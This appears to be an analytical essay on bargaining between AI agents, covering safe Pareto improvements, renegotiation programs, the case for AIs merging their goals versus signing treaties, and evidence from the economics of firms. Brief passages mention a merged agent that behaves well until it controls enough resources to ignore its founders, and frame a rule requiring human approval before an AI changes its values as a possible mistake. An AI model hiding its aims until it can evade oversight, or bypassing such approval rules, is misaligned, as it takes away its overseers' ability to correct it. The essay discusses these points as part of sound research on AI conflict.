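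In the running example, A and B could keep their demands of 0.68 and 0.48 but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if the demands clash. A wins the simulation with probability 0.6, and the winner takes the whole stake. A now expects 0.6 from failed talks instead of 0.5, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3. The agreement has no effect if the demands turn out to be compatible.

This differs from the lottery that could settle a dispute over an indivisible stake, because A and B don't have to accept a lottery as the best way to divide the stake, which they might refuse to do. If each is 90 percent sure that the other will be soft, being tough is worth 0.662 to A and 0.462 to B. These add up to more than 1, so no division or lottery gives both what they expect. Both can still agree to replace the real war with a simulated one, since each thinks it will probably get its way and loses nothing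 if it doesn't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the more general obstacle that even agents that can make binding joint commitments may not find one they both like if they disagree about what would happen without it.

The agents have to keep their original demands. Once failed talks are worth 0.6 to A, A does better by being tough whatever B does. If B expected 0.48 from a soft A, it might now get 0.4 from a simulated war, and would have been better off rejecting the scheme. A and B therefore have to bargain as though the simulated war were as bad for them as a real one.

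*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements with a story about two countries that want the same desert. Each country lets a trusted representative decide whether to claim it. By default, both representatives will send an army, and if both claim the desert, there is a war. The countries instead tell them to leave the armies at home and to treat clashing claims as if they were as bad as a war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones. The representatives face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same claims, but a clash is now harmless. Neither country needs to know how likely a clash is.

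Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study ways to improve every outcome at once without changing the agents' incentives. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash, two players who both swerve get 3 each, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. With side payments and some options that the players wouldn't normally use, they can replace every payoff with half its value plus 2.5. Each player then loses only 2 in a crash, and the other outcomes are at least as good as before. Since all the payoffs change by the same formula, neither player has a new reason to refuse to swerve. In computer experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common. No such improvement is possible in the running example, because every agreement there already uses the whole stake.

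### Would each agent choose this?

An improvement that would benefit every agent if all adopted it may still fail if each has to adopt it separately. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem using programs that renegotiate. Two such programs first work out what would happen under their original strategies. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes an improvement. They carry out the improvement if their proposals match and otherwise follow their original strategies.

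Against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, the program does what it would have done anyway. An agent therefore loses nothing by using the program, as long as it is certain that opponents won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. This certainty is the main condition in their first result. They also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, can read the other's program, and prefers to renegotiate if its own expected payoff is the same either way.

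But the proposals may not match. A might propose a simulated war while B proposes a lottery with better odds for itself, so their demands are still incompatible. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

An agent can include fallback outcomes without rewarding a rival for causing a breakdown if it includes only outcomes that improve on the breakdown and give the rival no more than its worst efficient payoff or its breakdown payoff, whichever is higher. If each agent is certain that its rival won't punish it for adding these outcomes, it does at least as well by adding them. When both add them, each gets at least its own worst efficient payoff. In the meeting example, the assistants would at least meet in the third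 slot, worth 1 to each owner. Macé and colleagues point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that two powers which would both rather yield to any demand than face total annihilation would avoid annihilation.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the running example, each side's worst efficient outcome is to surrender the whole stake, which is worth 0. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, both above that bound, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The guarantee matters when war is worse than surrender. If fighting cost each side 0.8, war would be worth −0.2 to A and −0.4 to B. The theorem would guarantee each at least 0, recovering at least 0.6 of the 1.6 that the war would have destroyed. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no better guarantee follows from their conditions. With some beliefs, even agents that renegotiate over many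 rounds end up barely above the bound. A and B can do much better if they both propose a simulated war, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will.

Parts of the argument are also unsettled. Lukas Finnveden noticed that if a program offers the fallback outcomes unconditionally, its rival has little to lose by bargaining harder. For this reason, an update to Macé and colleagues' article calls the argument against punishment "pretty questionable". The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to rivals that don't take advantage of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't formally confirmed that it works.

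Its agenda lists several other assumptions to examine. The proofs assume that the agents commit independently of each other, but real agents might announce a commitment early to influence a rival. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds if they do, but the group wants to check. Each agent must also be able to verify what its rival would have done if it had refused to take part. And it isn't clear which demands count as unchanged. An agent might demand 60 percent whether or not its rival joins the scheme, but only because it expected the rival to join. If it hadn't expected that, it would have demanded 50 percent.

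The group expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because the AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which could stop it from adopting a useful bargaining scheme when no human is left to ask. In April 2026, the group reported an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these schemes, even with a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. That impression may soon be out of date.

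### Bargaining over the weights

Two agents that want to merge must first agree on the weights, and they can deadlock over weights just as they can over shares. In the agenda's example of renegotiation, which is close to a failed merger, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share of those values, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With a safe Pareto improvement, both agents would keep their demands but try to take over without the device. They would still fight, but the outcome would be better than doomsday.

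Agreeing on weights might be harder than agreeing on a single territory, because the weights affect how the merged agent uses everything it will ever control. The higher stakes give each founder more to gain from committing first or insisting on its own standard of fairness. But they also make failure worse, which should make the founders more careful. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Merging would sometimes end a dispute. In the example with two sites, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ by a sixteenth of X, but a merged agent would choose the simple swap for almost any weights that both founders would accept. The founders could stop arguing about the sixteenth because they couldn't easily express it through the weights. Separate agents could also avoid the dispute by agreeing to trade only whole sites.

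The clearer advantage of a merger is that it prevents later disputes. If A and B negotiated separately over twenty new discoveries, with a 2 percent risk of deadlock each time, they would have about a 33 percent chance of at least one deadlock. A merger needs only one negotiation, but so does a treaty with a rule for future discoveries, such as giving A 60 percent of each or letting an arbitrator decide. A merger therefore reduces the number of negotiations only if the agents would otherwise settle their disputes one at a time.

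*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* favours a joint system over separate compatible ones, partly because a joint system removes bargaining between the systems. The article is about agreements between human developers, who may find it easier to agree before they know which arrangement will benefit them. But it also notes that they would have to agree on how the joint system trades off their goals, just as developers of separate systems would have to agree on which bargaining rules to share. If developers can agree on those tradeoffs that early, they can probably agree on shared bargaining rules too.

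## What merging itself costs, and what firms show

A merger is worthwhile only if its residual gain outweighs its drawbacks. In the first example of failed talks, where talks broke down one time in ten, a merger could add at most 0.02 of the stake. A 2 percent chance that the founders would accidentally build an agent that pursued neither of their goals would cancel that gain. Some drawbacks of merging also affect agents that sign a long treaty, so those drawbacks don't count against merging.

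### Mistakes in the new agent

Whether the founders merge or build an enforcer for a treaty, they have to check a new agent. How much they lose if they miss something depends on which they choose.

Suppose they miss a fatal flaw one time in fifty, and a flawed agent wastes everything it controls. A merged agent controls the whole stake, so the average loss is 0.02. An enforcer might hold only 16 percent of the stake. If it wastes that, and the war it fails to prevent destroys a fifth of the rest, the loss is about 0.33, or 0.007 on average. (This assumes that the flawed enforcer can't use what it holds to seize everything else.)

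Handing over resources in small steps protects the founders from each other, but not from a merged agent that behaves well until it controls enough resources to ignore them. A merger also replaces two agents with one. If the two had different designs, an attacker that found a weakness in one might not have been able to use it against the other.

### Goals inside a neural network

Dai's proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function that the founders can average with another. Richard Ngo questioned this in an online exchange with Dai. He argued that even if an advanced AI behaves as though it maximises a utility function, the function may be inside a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

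Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write it down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, then build an agent that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some AIs might have goals too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. Dai expected these to lose out to nearly as intelligent AIs with separable goals, which could coordinate better by merging.

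That last step assumes that merging is a large advantage. If merging adds little beyond what good contracts provide, AIs that can't merge are only slightly worse off, and competition won't eliminate them.

After isolating their goals, the founders also have to put them on a common scale. If A multiplies its utility function by 100, its behaviour doesn't change, since the same option still gets the highest score. But in an average with B's function, A's goals count 100 times as much. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the founders agree on a scale, and each would like its own function scaled up. Dai accepted that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the weights. If the founders overlook some part of what A cares about, the merged agent will sacrifice that part whenever doing so raises the score.

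A treaty avoids most of this. Each AI keeps its goals in their existing form, and the terms only have to mention things both sides can observe, such as territory or computing power. France could sell Louisiana without writing down everything it wanted. AIs with inseparable goals could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor to pursue it, but they would have to describe the compromise accurately enough to build that successor.

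### Weights chosen too early

The founders must fix the weights before they know how the world will turn out. A commenter in the same discussion worried that one goal might prove much easier than the other, and that the merged agent would then ignore the harder one.

For example, suppose a merged agent has 100 units of resources and values each paperclip as much as each thumbtack. After the merger, it turns out that one unit of resources makes two of one product but only one of the other. The agent makes 200 of the first product and none of the second.

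If the founders think either product is equally likely to be the cheap one, each expects to get 100 of its favourite from the merger. A treaty that split the resources evenly would give each founder 100 or 50, for an average of 75, so the merger looks better. But if paperclips are really 80 percent likely to be cheap, the founder that wants thumbtacks gets only 40 on average from the merger. The treaty would have given it 60 on average, and never fewer than 50.

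The founders could reserve some resources for each goal, but they would give up some of the gain they expected. A treaty could run the same risk if it promised all the resources to whichever side had the cheaper product. So the danger comes more from betting on uncertain odds than from merging, but an agent with fixed weights makes such bets automatically.

### Changing one's mind

Founders that merge can't later decide that they wanted something else. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that A has misdescribed its goals and would have discovered the mistake if it had stayed separate. Suppose also that the mistake halves the value of the merged agent's work to A. If A's share is worth 0.6, A loses 0.03 on average, more than the 0.02 the merger could have added for both founders together. An agent that knows exactly what it wants, such as more paperclips, doesn't face this risk.

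Waiting to make a deal can also forfeit gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining enough power to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase adds the same utility. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so either side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Together they need only 200 units, which leaves about 9,800 to bargain over.

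Once one side is 90 percent likely to win, it insists on about 3,981 units and the other on about 2.5, so the surplus falls to 6,016. At 99 percent, it is only 879. If both sides know that next year's news will move the odds from even to 90–10, waiting for the news reduces the surplus by 3,784 units whichever side it favours. The resources still exist, but the side that is ahead will accept only a much more lopsided deal.

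The size of this effect depends on how quickly resources lose value as a side gets more of them. For two AIs whose utility rises in proportion to their resources, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 10,001 units, whatever the odds of winning. Those AIs would make a deal only to avoid the costs of fighting, and waiting doesn't shrink their surplus.

Forethought sets the value of early deals against the risk that people will make them before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. The paper suggests several safeguards:

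- The parties could agree to review the deal later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove.
- They could let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judged that one side had seriously misunderstood the terms.
- Society could forbid anyone to stake more than, for example, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources.

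All of these are easier to include in a treaty than in a complete merger. A review does little good if neither founder is left to take part in it, and a cap means keeping most resources out of the merger. The founders could build an agent that later splits back into two, but they would have to specify both halves in advance.

Being able to leave has disadvantages too. As Forethought points out, the stronger side can demand better terms when a fixed-term deal expires, so both may race to be stronger by then. A treaty long enough to prevent this has much of a merger's rigidity and also risks locking in the wrong terms. Its one remaining advantage is that the two agents are still separate and can change the terms whenever both want to.

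### Why companies merge

Dai began with companies, and they are the best-studied case of parties that can write contracts with each other but sometimes combine instead.

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets organise production well. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains that Coase saw firms and markets as alternative ways to coordinate the same work, and wanted economists to explain why people choose one or the other. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Instead of negotiating with a contractor over every task, an employer can sign one long-term contract with an employee who agrees to follow instructions. A firm should therefore keep taking on activities until the next one would cost as much to manage as to buy from outside.

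Williamson explained when those market costs are high. People can't foresee everything, so every complex contract leaves gaps. The gaps do little harm if both sides can easily find other partners, but they matter a great deal if the two have invested in something that is useful only to each other. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer 2010) illustrates this with oil wells. A well on the coast can sell to any passing tanker, but a well in the desert depends on one pipeline to one refinery. Once the pipeline exists, the refinery's owner can demand a lower price, so common ownership makes more sense for the desert well.

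Williamson also warns against showing only that some cost of trading is large, because the cost must also be smaller inside a firm. The residual gain applies the same test to AI mergers.

#### Why not one enormous firm?

If integration solves these problems, it is hard to see how it could do harm. After a merger, the owner could tell the managers to carry on as though they still ran separate firms, and intervene only when doing so would improve results. The merged firm would then do at least as well as the separate ones. *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (Foss, 2006) reports Williamson's argument that if this were possible, a single firm would organise all economic activity. Dai's idea that a society of AIs might merge into one follows similar reasoning.

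Williamson answered that owners can't credibly promise to intervene only when it helps, because no court will enforce such a promise. Managers who expect the owner to take the benefit of their improvements have less reason to make any. In Michael Riordan's version, as Crémer describes it, the owner controls the accounts and would rather understate a manager's success than pay a large bonus for it.

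### How ownership affects investment

Grossman and Hart (1986) formally modeled this trade-off in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They objected that earlier theories didn't explain why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as a self-interested employee. In their theory, owning something means having the right to decide whatever the contracts about it leave open.

For example, a publisher hires a printer to print a certain number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. The two can still agree on a second run, but the printer can charge more if it owns the press than if the publisher does.

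In the model, the two sides always reach an efficient agreement at this stage, because they have the same information and bargaining uses up no resources. The waste happens earlier, when each side has to invest before bargaining. Each may invest too little because the other will get part of the benefit.

In an example with invented numbers, A can make an investment that costs 15 and adds 20 to what A and B earn together, and B can make one that costs 6 and adds 10. If they later failed to agree, an investor that owned both firms would still get the full benefit of its own investment, one that owned only its own firm would get 40 percent, and one that owned neither would get nothing. They always agree, though, and split the gains from agreeing equally, so each investor receives the average of what its investment would earn it without an agreement and what the investment adds to their joint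 earnings with one.

If the firms are separate, A receives (8 + 20)/2 = 14, which is less than the investment costs, so A doesn't invest. B receives (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and does invest.

| Ownership | A receives (cost 15) | B receives (cost 6) | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 14 | 7 | B | 4 |
| A owns both | 20 | 5 | A | 5 |
| B owns both | 10 | 10 | B | 4 |

When A buys B's firm, A starts to invest and B stops. The net gain rises from 4 to 5 because A's investment is worth slightly more than B's. If A's investment added only 18, the purchase would reduce the net gain from 4 to 3.

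If both invested, the net gain would be 9, but no pattern of ownership achieves that. Grossman and Hart show that if the two sides could specify either the investments or the later decisions in advance, a contract would achieve it, and who owned what would make no difference.

A merged AI would also make both investments, since it would bear all the costs and receive all the benefits. Its residual gain would be 5 if the separate AIs couldn't write contracts about their investments, and nothing if they could.

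Grossman and Hart also show that separate ownership comes close to the best possible result when each firm's success depends mainly on its own decisions. Similarly, AI agents that work far apart and rarely affect each other would have little reason to merge, even if their contracts were poor.

### What integrated companies do

If companies bought their suppliers mainly because contracts with them worked badly, they would probably use those suppliers afterwards. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) studied American companies that own plants in two industries, one of which makes an input that the other uses. About half of the plants in the supplying industry reported no shipments to their own company's plants in the other.

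*Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, examines about 6.3 million shipments from 1993 and 1997. The median plant sent its own company 0.4 percent of its shipments, or less than 0.1 percent by value. Only 1.2 percent of plants shipped exclusively within their company. Because these plants were larger than average, internal shipments still made up 16 percent of the total. Among about 300 plants whose purchase had given a company two linked stages of production for the first time, 68 percent sent nothing to the rest of the company.

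Atalay and colleagues suggest that companies own such plants mainly to share management, marketing knowledge and research. After a takeover, plants began making products their new owner already made and shipping to places it already shipped to. Knowledge is hard to trade by contract, because a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it and doesn't need to pay once it has seen it. AI agents might get around this by letting a copy of the buyer examine the idea in a secure box like the one proposed for inspections.

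Ownership does affect shipments, however. In *How Wide Is the Firm Border?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019) compared shipments within and between companies. Both fall with distance, but at any given distance companies ship more to their own plants than to other companies' plants. Owning one more plant at a later stage of production in a given ZIP code raises a company's shipments there by as much as a 40 percent shorter distance would.

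Most plants ship little to other plants in their own company, but they may still find it costly to deal with outside companies. Similarly, Porsche makes all its cars in Europe but sold more than two-thirds of them elsewhere in the first half of 2019. Exporting added costs, but the sales were still profitable.

The 40 percent figure measures the effect on shipments, so it can't be used to calculate a residual gain. It also combines every possible advantage of common ownership, including some that have nothing to do with contracts. One case study that the paper mentions estimated costs directly and found that a naval shipbuilder's costs would nearly double if it bought all its inputs from outside.

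Some evidence suggests that companies integrate less when contracts work better. The 2019 paper cites research showing that Indian manufacturers make more of their own inputs in states where contract enforcement is slow. Crémer notes that better information technology has let companies separate stages of production more than ever before. But Atalay and colleagues find that ownership has a larger effect on shipments in industries that use information technology intensively, so better technology doesn't necessarily make ownership less important.

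### How far the comparison applies to AI

A merged AI would have no managers with aims of their own, so it could do whatever the two original AIs would have done separately, and do something different only when that would serve the agreed goals better. Dai was right that this removes the main drawback of integration.

But much of the benefit of merging would disappear too. Companies integrate largely because their contracts have gaps and because courts can't check how much effort or care each side puts in. AI agents might fill a gap within seconds of noticing it, record every decision, and let a jointly built arbitrator check the records. The evidence on companies doesn't show whether AI would reduce the drawbacks of merging faster than it reduced the benefits.

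The comparison also leaves out some problems that only AIs would face. When one company buys another, the seller can spend the money on whatever they like, and the buyer doesn't need to know what that is. The buyer can also resell the business if the purchase was a mistake. Founders of a merged AI have to build their own goals into it, and they can't sell it if they get those goals wrong.

Agency costs could also return. A merged agent spread over great distances would have to delegate to copies of itself, and copies that learned different things might develop different aims. It would then have to monitor them, as a company monitors its managers. Two separate agents that each ran many copies would have the same problem, so this counts against merging only if a compromise between two sets of goals is harder to keep stable than either set alone.
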